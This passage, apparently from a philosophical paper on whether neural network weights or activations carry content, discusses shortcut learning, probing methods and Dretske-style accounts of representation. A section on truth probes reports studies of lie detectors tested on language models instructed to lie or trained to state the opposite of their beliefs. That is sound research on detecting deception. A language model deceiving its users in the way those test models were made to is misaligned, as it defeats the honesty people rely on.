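Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for the same effects in networks that learn from images. They generated pictures of objects that varied in shape, texture and color. In some training sets, each shape always appeared in the same color, so either feature was enough to give the right label. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and used probes to measure how well they could read each feature off the activations.

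After training, color was almost perfectly readable in AlexNet. Shape was much less so, and in some layers it was even harder to read than before training. When shape and texture varied together, shape was easier to read. The order was the same in both kinds of network, and it matched how well a probe could read the features from the networks' random starting weights. Color was perfectly readable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer before any training, so a new network does contain something like Dretske's ready-made indicators. Training then enhanced the feature that the random weights happened to make easiest to read, although the other feature predicted the label equally well.

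To see which feature a network uses, not just which one a probe can read, Hermann and Lampinen ran a simpler experiment in which each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. Half the list carried an easy feature that a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a difficult one that requires an exclusive-or. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. To measure the network's reliance on one feature, they tested it on data in which the other no longer predicted the label. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the difficult one. The network was small and had 256 training examples, and more data might have changed the result. But the experiment shows that a network can rely more on an easy feature than on a difficult one that predicts the label better.

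Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call the two factors predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Their artificial data let them vary one while holding the other fixed, as rerunning case B with a different input 2 does on a small scale. They compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the less predictive feature, at 0.85, had 64 times the scale of the other, networks relied on it more than the best classifier would. This excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

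They also made pictures containing a circle and a square, where each shape's color carried one feature. A ResNet-18 relied more on whichever shape covered more of the image, even when that shape predicted the label less reliably. In photographs of birds where the background usually matched the kind of bird, the network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. It recognized birds better when the researchers removed the background's color or reduced its area.

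Hermann and colleagues found that networks without squeezing functions had hardly any bias towards the more available feature, whereas the unit in case B has no squeezing function and is strongly biased. The results differ because of noise. Their features varied randomly within each class, so there was a single best pair of weights, and doubling an input's scale would halve its final weight and leave its contribution the same. Case B has no noise and no single best pair, so the inputs' scales determine the final weights. When there is almost no noise and the scales are 1 and 2, their formula for a network without squeezing functions weights the inputs in the same ratio as case B. In networks with squeezing functions, the bias remains even with noise.

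A feature's prominence in a network's activations can depend on more than its influence on the output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report two features through two separate outputs, so that it needed both. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the difficult one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the layer before the output. Training on the difficult feature first narrowed the gap. The gap vanished only when they did this and also counted every pattern of the four inputs as part of the difficult feature. So training order and the number of ways to encode a feature can affect its prominence, even if the network's answers are the same.

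### Shares of the data, leftover error and competing signals

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) helps explain why a network relies on one correlation more than another. It studies what happens when most training examples share a feature that doesn't always go with the label. In its model, examples form clusters, and networks without squeezing functions learn the features of larger clusters faster. Lim, Kim and Moon show that the larger clusters also keep more influence at the end of training, unless the examples within each cluster are nearly identical. This differs from case A, where input 1 catches up given enough time.

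In their formula, the gap between the weights of large and small clusters depends on how much the examples vary within each cluster. Suppose the cluster centers are at a distance of 1 from zero and at right angles to one another. If the examples in each cluster vary around its center with a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.64, and a cluster with the other 10% gets 0.17. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The derivation is for linear networks, but Lim and colleagues found similar behavior in experiments with a small network with squeezing functions and a ResNet-18. In the data sets they examined, such as handwritten digits where a small patch in the corner usually appeared with one label, the misleading feature predicted the labels less well than the proper one but was more available.

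*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies images where fine detail predicts the label better than broad, slowly varying patterns. Networks trained on these images still learned from a few broad patterns. The paper attributes this to gradient starvation, in which learning the broad patterns reduces the error and leaves little of it to change the weights for fine detail. Without the broad patterns, the networks could learn from the fine detail. Input 1 in case B gets a weight of only 0.2 for the same reason, since learning from input 2 removes most of the error first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes a similar effect in networks that combine two kinds of sensor. Training may give priority to the sensor that is quicker to learn from, even if it contributes less to the task. In a simple model, whether this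 happens depends only on the statistics of the two sensors' data.

### The training procedure as a further cause

These explanations all start from the data, but the developers' choice of training procedure can also change which correlation controls the output. Adam, the most common alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In case B, this would cancel input 2's advantage in step size, so both weights would move equally and end at one third. Input 2 would then contribute two thirds of the output instead of four fifths, so it would still outweigh input 1 when the two conflict, but by less.

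*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a larger difference between the two methods in a two-layer network trained to separate artificial clusters. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. Adam also generalized better in experiments on data with misleading correlations. But Adam doesn't eliminate the effect. Hermann and Lampinen trained their image networks with Adam, and the networks still strongly favored one of two equally reliable features.

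The number of examples in each step may matter too. Cases A and B use full-batch training, which averages over all the examples at every step, but in practice each step usually uses a small random sample. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves a theorem in which full-batch training favors features that are easy to learn but misleading, while training on small samples favors features that are strictly correct. The theorem assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks specialized for different features, so it is better evidence that sampling can matter than that sampling will correct a given network.

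*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest message that states a rule and then corrects the rule's mistakes. On this view, which rule is learned depends on the amount of data. Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to state and gets 90% of labels right, while a complex one takes 100 bits and makes no mistakes. Correcting the simple rule takes about 0.47 bits per label, so the complex rule gives the shorter message once there are more than about 192 examples. In tests on partly artificial data, networks switched between features in the order this calculation predicts. If the theory is right, the history that explains a state includes the number of training examples as well as what they showed. More data can also do harm, because it can favor learning a complex feature that is unreliable.

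*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that researchers use "simple" for several properties that don't always go together. For example, a function can be simple because it varies slowly across its inputs, or because it reacts little to small changes in them. In case B, the starting weights could decide the winner. The paper also argues that random steps of finite size can erase part of the starting weights' influence, while very small, smooth steps may preserve it.

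How much of that influence survives also seems to differ between features. When Hermann and Lampinen trained two networks separately on the same task, their activations were more alike for shape (a correlation of 0.62) than for texture (0.41), which is harder to learn. The correlation between two untrained networks was 0.62. So for a hard feature, the same examples and procedure may produce quite different internal states from one run to the next. A claim about why a given unit came to respond to texture would have to consider that run's starting weights.

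## Whether the learned content belongs to activations or to weights

The learned content could belong to either a network's activations or its weights. The choice matters because activations change with every input and the trained weights don't, so content in one can't explain everything that content in the other can.

### Matching Dretske's roles to a network

In Dretske's rat, state C comes and goes with the light, and learning builds up the connection through which C moves the paw. Activations resemble C because they also come and go, and the weights on a unit's outgoing connections resemble C's connection to the paw. On this mapping, the activation is the indicator and acquires the content, and the weights only give it its effects.

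Dretske's definition of information supports this reading. If one of the 208 sonar echoes is picked at random, the probability that it came from the cylinder is 111/208, or about 0.53. Knowing all 744 weights doesn't change that probability, because the weights are the same for every echo, so they can't carry information about where a particular echo came from. Knowing a hidden unit's activation may raise the probability to nearly 1.

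A language model has more things that could carry content. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory distinguishes the contents of weights from the contents of activations and argues against looking for a single carrier. A language model's attention heads, which compare the activations for different words, can use the distance between two activations, so that distance can have content too. An older kind of network that compresses a whole text into one list of activations has no step that measures such distances, so it cannot use them.

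But weights do differ between networks, depending on what each network was trained on. They might therefore carry information about past echoes, though not about the present one.

### Skokowski's implicit beliefs

Skokowski builds his account on this possibility. He starts with the activations of a network that learns to recognize chairs through a camera. Its input layer is a screen of 100 × 100 units, each standing for a black or white pixel. Apart from rare tricks, a chair-shaped pattern on the screen carries the information that a chair is in front of the camera. One such trick is the Ames chair, a set of scattered pieces that looks like a chair from one viewpoint.

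He then applies the same idea to the weights, W, which he takes to carry information about the learning history, H, that caused them. He argues that W occurs only if H does, because an untrained network is extremely unlikely to be in such a state. He calls this the argument from large numbers.

A network that classified the 104 sonar test echoes by tossing a coin would get 94 or more right about once in 10^18 tries. The odds for a network with random weights are probably better, since a network tends to give similar echoes similar outputs, but they are still poor enough to make training by far the likelier explanation. Skokowski adds that the brain is much more complicated than most networks, so a brain structure that links certain perceptions to certain movements is even more likely to be the result of learning. He excludes reflexes, which an animal can inherit. He suggests that the brain's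 version of weight change may be long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between nerve cells.

Skokowski says that W carries an implicit belief. According to his later paper *Structural Content* (2004), agents do not explicitly use the content of such states in practical reasoning. The content still helps to explain their behavior, and the physical state that carries it helps to cause that behavior, given their other beliefs and desires at the time. *Philosophy Colloquium* (2004), an attendee's notes on his talk "Structural Content," mentions a boy and a bike as his example. Presumably the point is that the boy's desire to visit a friend, and his belief about where the friend lives, explain why he sets off but not how he stays upright, which his history of practice has to explain. Skokowski calls such histories "environmental reasons" for states like W.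 They are reasons why the state exists, though the boy never weighs them.

Even if we set aside a network that has such weights without training, the argument from large numbers only makes chance an unlikely source of the weights. It doesn't distinguish one kind of training from another. The metal affected the weights only through the 60 numbers and the labels, so training on the same numbers and labels generated by a computer program, with no cylinder involved, would have produced the same W. W therefore carries the information that training on such numbers took place, but not that metal was involved. If we define H more narrowly, as training on echoes from real metal, W can occur without H.

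W also fits Dretske's idea of recruitment poorly. The rat's state indicated the light before it controlled the paw, but W doesn't exist until H has produced it, so nothing W indicates about H can have helped to install W. Explaining the network's verdicts by W's content is therefore just explaining them by W's history. That history may explain the verdicts well, but W's content adds nothing to the explanation.

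Information about a training run also differs from a belief. W's information about H concerns only the past, whereas "Echoes with this pattern come from metal" is general and could turn out false in a new stretch of sea. Skokowski needs something further, such as a function, to get from the information to the belief.

### Sixteen propositions in the same weights

If weights have content, we should be able to ask which part of it helped cause a given output. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that for some networks this question makes no sense. They were writing about beliefs, which we ordinarily think of as separate states with meanings that cause behavior on some occasions and not on others. On this view, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may want to send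 some e-mail and to see her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. If she goes, there is a fact about which desire caused her to go.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, to judge sixteen simple statements, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have fleas"). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs encoded the animal and the other eight encoded the property. They trained it by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B in the same way on those sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs".

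Deleting one statement from an ordinary database leaves the others intact, but Network A has no comparable item to delete. The codes for all three animals begin with two ones, so the weights from the first two input units affect the answer to every statement. The fifteenth input unit is on for nine of the sixteen statements, including "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have gills". Ramsey and colleagues also could not identify a part of Network B that stored the extra statement, because the two networks differed in many places and the differences did not correspond to individual statements. They concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in one of the network's answers.

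Some of this overlap comes from the codes they chose. If each statement had its own input unit, it would also have its own four weights into the hidden layer, and setting those to zero would remove that statement alone. But such a network could not take in a statement that was not in its training set. Network A was not trained on "Cats have legs" or "Cats have scales", but it could correctly accept the first and reject the second because statements about cats and dogs shared weights.

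Ramsey and colleagues consider both activations and weights as possible bearers of content when they reply to objections. One objection is that each statement produces its own pattern across the four hidden units, so that pattern could be the belief. They answer that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it until today, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time. Another objection is that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They accept that the disposition lasts, but reply that the same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions, so we can't say that one was active and another idle.

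Ramsey and colleagues also point out that many networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and they hold that these networks have nothing in common that we can describe in terms of weights and units. This is awkward for Skokowski, because the members of W likewise perform similarly but may differ in their weights. If they share nothing else, it is unclear that W is one kind of physical state with one content.

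They concluded that if networks like these are the right models of human memory, then beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejects this inference. She defends a "minimalist" reading, on which common sense assumes much less about how beliefs are stored.

One can also accept the overlap and still explain outputs by stored information. The difficulty comes from storing several things in the same place, not from distribution itself, since a word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still be able to delete it. Even with overlap, a comparison can pick out one item. Suppose Network A rejects "Fish have eggs" and Network B, which was trained on an extra statement, accepts it. The extra statement explains the difference, although no separate part of B contains it. This explanation is informative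 because adding some other statement might have left the answer unchanged. But it explains only why B is disposed to answer as it does, not what happened inside B on any one occasion.

### Looking for separate parts in the weights

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden code with a separate part for each proposition would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely. Researchers have since started to look for separate parts in trained weights, though not specifically for parts that correspond to propositions.

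Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the aim as splitting this list into components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering for any one input. The components that matter must also be enough to compute the output, whichever of the others are kept or removed. This last requirement is meant to rule out components that look inactive only because their effects cancel, as the earlier *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes clear.

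The first such method needed a lot of memory, because every component was as large as the whole network, and its users had to guess in advance how many components each input would need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each table of weights into simpler tables whose rows are all multiples of a single row. These simpler tables can be combined into larger components afterwards.

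If such components exist, it makes sense to ask which of a network's stored abilities contributed to a given output, and Ramsey and colleagues would be wrong to deny this. But the search is biased toward finding them, since it trains the components to be few and separate. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* also assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in its weights, which held approximately in the networks it studied. And *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a table of weights can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which split matches what the network does. It uses activations to narrow the choice, by switching off one component at a time and measuring how much each feature in the activations changes. So even when the content is supposed to be in the weights, finding its parts depends on what the weights do to activations. A component may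 also be an operation such as "attend to the previous word" rather than a belief.

### Tacit knowledge

Requiring weights to store content discretely may be too strict. Martin Davies proposed a weaker standard in 1990, tacit knowledge, which Budding (2025) applies to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know*. It falls between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it contains a statement of the rule and consults it. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to "pointy ears mean cat" and to "slitted pupils mean cat", and we can't tell from its answers so far which one it follows. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no statement of the rule, but something inside it that corresponds to the rule guides what it does.

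Davies's main requirement for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity. When several inputs depend on the same piece of knowledge, the same mechanism must connect them all to their outputs. If a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris", the same internal factor should be responsible both times. A network that memorized each sentence separately would give the same answers without tacit knowledge. Davies also requires that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs with similar meanings share a property that activates the common mechanism.

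Davies denied that networks with distributed activations could meet this last requirement. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so the word has no fixed property that could trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that language models need to meet only a weaker version of the requirement. They give words with similar meanings similar activation patterns, and she argues that this similarity is enough for the same mechanism to process them.

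Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's activations so that it no longer completed a factual sentence correctly, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. Activations in certain middle layers mattered most. They then changed weights in those layers to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's completions of paraphrases mostly changed too, while its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that a common mechanism produces the related completions, since changing a memorized sentence should have affected only that sentence.

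The success of the edits is also some evidence against the claim that facts stored in overlapping weights can't be separated, because Henry's forgetting about the keys requires little more than such an edit. But an edit can override an old fact without deleting it, so its success doesn't show how training stored the original. The edits were also imperfect, and Budding notes that the same units often take part in several processes.

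Meng and colleagues restored activations to choose which weights to edit. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work and found that editing weights in other places was about as effective. Restoring activations shows where information passes on the way to one answer, while editing weights shows where a change will alter a whole family of answers, so the two methods need not pick out the same places.

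A rule contained in the weights may not cause any particular output. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, a 1998 paper on Davies's criterion, allows that implicit rules might be psychologically real without being causally efficacious.

### Standing dispositions and single outputs

Suppose the sonar network outputs "cylinder" for an echo from a rock, and someone explains the error by saying that the network had learned what metal sounds like. The weights that contain this learning were the same when the network correctly output "rock" for the next echo, so they can't have caused the difference between the two outputs. At most they are a structuring cause, and the triggering cause is in the activations that the first echo produced. Skokowski's own account also rules out this explanation, since an agent doesn't use the content of an implicit belief as a reason.

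The mistake is easier to make with language models, because it sounds natural to explain their answers by what they know. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and ends by asking where the tower is, and the model answers "Paris". The model may have copied the word from the prompt without using any fact stored in its weights. If so, knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris doesn't explain this answer, even if the weights do store that fact and it explains why the model gives the same answer to people who don't mention the city.

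Editing the weights can help separate the two explanations. If the model still answers "Paris" to the same prompt after an edit changes the tower's stored location to Rome, the answer did not need the stored fact. This doesn't quite prove that the fact played no role before the edit, because copying may have produced the answer only once the fact was gone, just as Alice might have gone to the office to send e-mail if she had not wanted to see her assistant.

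Content in the activations can also be mistaken for content stored in the weights. If a probe can read "Paris" from the activations just after the prompt mentions it, that is evidence of what the model is processing at that moment, but not that training stored the fact in the weights. With a different prompt, the model may place the Eiffel Tower somewhere else.

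## What statistics of the finished network can and cannot show

Once training is over, the weights and the input determine every activation, and the activations determine the output. (A language model may pick its next word at random, but the weights and the input still determine the probabilities.) Anyone who has the finished network can therefore work out how it will respond to an echo or a sentence it has never been given, and how it would have responded if one activation had been higher or one weight had been zero. If explaining an output means saying what it depended on and how it would have differed in other circumstances, then a full description of the finished network explains every output, which seems to leave nothing for content to explain.

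Brain researchers can only imagine having a full description of the system they study. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that with artificial networks the only limit is whether the computations are feasible. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants from the physical facts about him. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes this as a model for interpreting AI systems. A network's present weights and activations are facts of the kind Lewis had in mind, and a defender of the statistical description can use them to pose a dilemma. If they determine what the network believes, talk of its beliefs only summarizes them. If they don't, its beliefs make no difference to its outputs, because the weights and activations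 already determine those.

Dretske would answer that the description leaves out why the network has these weights. But the history of the weights doesn't obviously involve content either, since the training rule uses only activations, weights and errors. A defender of content first needs a reason to call a state a representation, and philosophers disagree about whether responding reliably to some feature is enough.

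### Representations and relays

William Ramsey, one of the three philosophers who built Network A, thinks statistics of the finished network are not enough to show that its states are representations. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that anyone who calls a physical state a representation has to explain how it serves as one in the system, which he calls the job description challenge. As Ward (2026) also stresses, this question is separate from what the state is about. A theory might establish that a hidden unit represents metal if it represents anything, without giving any reason to think that it represents anything.

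Ramsey criticizes the "receptor" notion of representation, on which a state represents a stimulus because it responds to that stimulus and then influences other states. He thinks this describes a relay. The immune system also responds selectively to certain things and sets off further events, and we can explain how without mentioning representation. The sonar network's "metal" unit becomes more active for some inputs and raises the activation of an output unit, and on Ramsey's view we could drop the word "metal" without losing any of the explanation. He also argues that saying a network's weights tacitly represent what it knows only describes the network's dispositions. He does accept some inner representations. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Representation Reconsidered*, he thinks a state can qualify by being part of a model or simulation that the system uses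 to solve a problem. An example would be a stored family tree that a program searches to find out how two people are related.

Rupert replies on Dretske's behalf that one step in this argument proves too much. Electrostatic forces act everywhere in nature, including when cells copy DNA, but it doesn't follow that the concepts of molecular biology explain nothing. Likewise, correlations may be everywhere and still play a special role in minds. Rupert proposes that a state that correlates with something becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions. It has to belong to a system whose interacting parts produce intelligent behavior. It has to contribute to behavior concerning the thing it correlates with. And its role has to depend on a distinctively cognitive process, and he gives backpropagation as one example.

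His main reason for keeping content is that we describe intelligent behavior by the things it is directed at. Suppose a state in a person's brain correlates with the presence of an acquaintance, John, and helps cause the person both to say "Hi, John" and to hand over something John had asked to borrow. A description of sounds and arm movements would miss that both actions are directed at John. Similarly, we can explain why an output unit reached 0.8 without mentioning metal, but we can't explain why the sonar network is right about 90.4% of new echoes without mentioning cylinders and rocks, because whether an answer is right depends on which of them produced the echo.

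Ramsey could accept this and still deny that the unit represents metal. A correlation also helps explain why a thermostat keeps a house warm, since its strip bends with the temperature. Rupert's case therefore rests on the other two conditions, and the sonar network may not meet the first of them. Rupert sets aside one of Ramsey's examples, a car with sensors around its edge, because it doesn't display a wide variety of intelligent behavior, and a device that sorts echoes into two classes displays even less. A language model is more likely to meet this condition.

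*Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor notion by limiting it to systems we regard as organisms. But then whether a hidden unit represents anything depends on how people regard the network, whereas Dretske wanted an account of meaning that doesn't rely on interpreters.

### How a probe works

Most claims that a network represents something rest on probes. For the sonar network with 12 hidden units, the steps would be:

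1. Choose a feature, such as whether the echo came from the cylinder, and label every echo.
2. Run the echoes through the network and record the 12 hidden activations for each. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
3. Train a classifier on some of these lists. A linear probe here has 13 adjustable numbers, a weight for each activation and a constant. It multiplies, adds, and answers "cylinder" if the total is above zero.
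4. Test the probe on echoes that it did not train on.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. Answering "cylinder" every time would be right for 111 of the 208 echoes, or 53%, so a probe that scores 60% does only slightly better.

A high score shows that the activations carry information about the feature in a form that this kind of classifier can extract. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish this from whether the information is relevant to the system's goals and whether the system uses it. The second input in case A is easy to decode and still matches the target 90% of the time, but it has almost no effect on the output because its weight has fallen almost to zero. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an experiment in which probes could decode even a property that researchers had added at random to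 half of a network's inputs.

Ivanova and colleagues suggest also predicting activations from features, the reverse of decoding. Two features may be equally easy to decode even though one accounts for far more of the variation in the layer. The reverse prediction would bring us closer to what the layer mainly responds to, though a feature's share of the variation can differ from its influence on the output.

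### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful enough classifier could identify objects from the signals in the retina, even though the retina doesn't recognize objects. No later layer of a network can contain more information about the input than the input itself, so an unlimited probe could do at least as well with the 60 sonar numbers as with the hidden layer. Its success would therefore show only what the probe can learn.

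Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

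| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have memorized most of its answers. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

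*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind the control, that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. Each random tag depends only on its word, so activations that identify the word already contain what a probe needs to look up the tag. The paper reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested that it was selective.

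*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still takes high selectivity as a sign that activations "genuinely" encode a property, but a control excludes only the rival explanation it was built for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a language model's written-out reasoning will yield the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes all beat the controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. This result excludes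 position as the whole explanation, but not other correlates that the shuffling didn't control for.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

The same problem arises for the claim that language models represent whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two methods. Azaria and Mitchell's method trains a small network on activations labeled "true" or "false". The method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) uses no labels. It answers each question with both "Yes" and "No" and looks for a direction in the activations on which the two answers get opposite values, such as 0.9 for "Yes" and about 0.1 for "No".

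Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30b and found that they failed to generalize "in very basic ways". *Truth is Universal* explains that classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". In training sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", truth goes together with other features, such as whether the words often occur near each other. "Paris is not in France" is false, but its words still often occur near each other, so a probe that had learned that feature would classify it as true. The method without labels could similarly pick out the answer that most people would give instead of the true one, because each of these properties belongs to exactly one answer in each pair.

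Levinstein and Herrmann argue that such methods would probably fail even if the models do have beliefs. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, instead attribute the failures to weaker models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. When they gave one model random weights, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the distinction themselves. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a lenient threshold, and passing the negation test rules out only one of the properties that correlate with truth.

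In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer questions in the role of people with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested could not reliably flag the falsehoods, especially when true and false answers came from the same role. They call for training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts.

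*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. Across 31 models instructed to lie, all four did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they verifiably believed, the activation probes did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the check on the models' beliefs favored beliefs that appeared in that reasoning.

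### Agreement between networks

If networks that differ in design and data arrive at the same internal arrangement, the arrangement might seem to reflect the world. To check whether two networks' arrangements match, researchers give both the same inputs and compare how similar each network's activations are for each pair of inputs. They can't compare activations unit by unit, since the networks may have different numbers of units. Measures of this kind are called kernel alignment. Suppose the inputs are pictures of a cat, a dog and a truck. One network's activations might have a similarity of 0.9 for cat and dog, 0.1 for cat and truck, and 0.2 for dog and truck, while another's have 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. The two lists are almost perfectly correlated, so the networks are strongly aligned.

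In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues found that models' representations become more aligned as the models get larger and better, even between models of images and models of text. They proposed that the models are converging because there is one reality, which any capable enough model will approximate. Landau and Keren (2026) examine this bold conclusion in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

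Some of this agreement may be chance. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with the size of a model. As a rough illustration, a unit unrelated to a feature will still correlate with it more strongly than 0.2, in either direction, about 0.4% of the time over 208 echoes. We would therefore expect about one such correlation for every 20 features among 12 unrelated units, and about 16 for every feature among 4,000. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for size, many of the reported alignments disappeared. The remaining agreement was more local and related to particular tasks, a view they call "Aristotelian". Agreement can also arise without any learning, since Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks were as similar to each other as the trained ones were for shape.

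Landau and Keren's own objection would stand even if all the alignment were real. An alignment score compares the relations among one network's activations with the relations among another's. Those relations would be the same whether the networks were tracking animals, patterns of reflected light, or the labels people give to pictures. Alignment can show that a way of grouping inputs is useful to many networks. Landau and Keren argue that to say what the groups stand for, we also need to know which states have content, what they do in the network, and how they contribute to its successes and failures.

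### Representation without a history

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, tries to meet demands like these using only the present system. He describes a 2023 proposal by Jacqueline Harding, a co-author of the paper with Geiger and Icard, as similar to his own, and refers to it for how to measure the information in a network's activations. On Yetman's account, a system's state R represents a feature z if four conditions hold:

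1. Information: R carries information about z.
2. Exploitability: the system can make its z-related behavior depend on R in a way that fits the information. A street map that is good only for mopping up milk fails this.
3. Behavior: using the information enables the system to behave robustly in relation to z, so that small changes in the circumstances don't upset the behavior.
4. Role: R is part of the mechanism that produces this behavior.

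His notion of information, mutual information, is weaker than Dretske's. It measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the "metal" unit is active for 100 of the 111 cylinder echoes and for 10 of the 97 rock echoes. Before we look at the unit, our uncertainty about the source of an echo is 0.997 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Afterward it averages 0.47 bits, so the unit carries about 0.53 bits. On Dretske's definition, an active unit does not carry the information that the echo came from metal, because that requires a probability of 1 and the probability here is 100/110.

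The fourth condition rules out many correlates. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works, but nothing its owner does while navigating concerns ink. Yetman says the four conditions are together sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. He requires behavior to be robust rather than successful, because someone who always holds a map upside down reliably gets lost but still has a map.

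Geiger and colleagues illustrate what a state's role might be with a small network that takes two pairs of numbers and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Its first two hidden units compute the first number minus the second and the second minus the first, with negative results set to zero. Both units are zero exactly when the two numbers are equal, so together they carry the information that the first pair matches, which neither unit carries alone. Researchers can test this interpretation by altering the activations and checking that the output changes as predicted. But Geiger and colleagues also show that we can describe the same computation with different intermediate steps, and translate between the two descriptions without losing information. The choice of description depends on which alterations we treat as basic, and they warn that lax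 rules about this may let too many things count as representations.

### Several correlates and no standard of error

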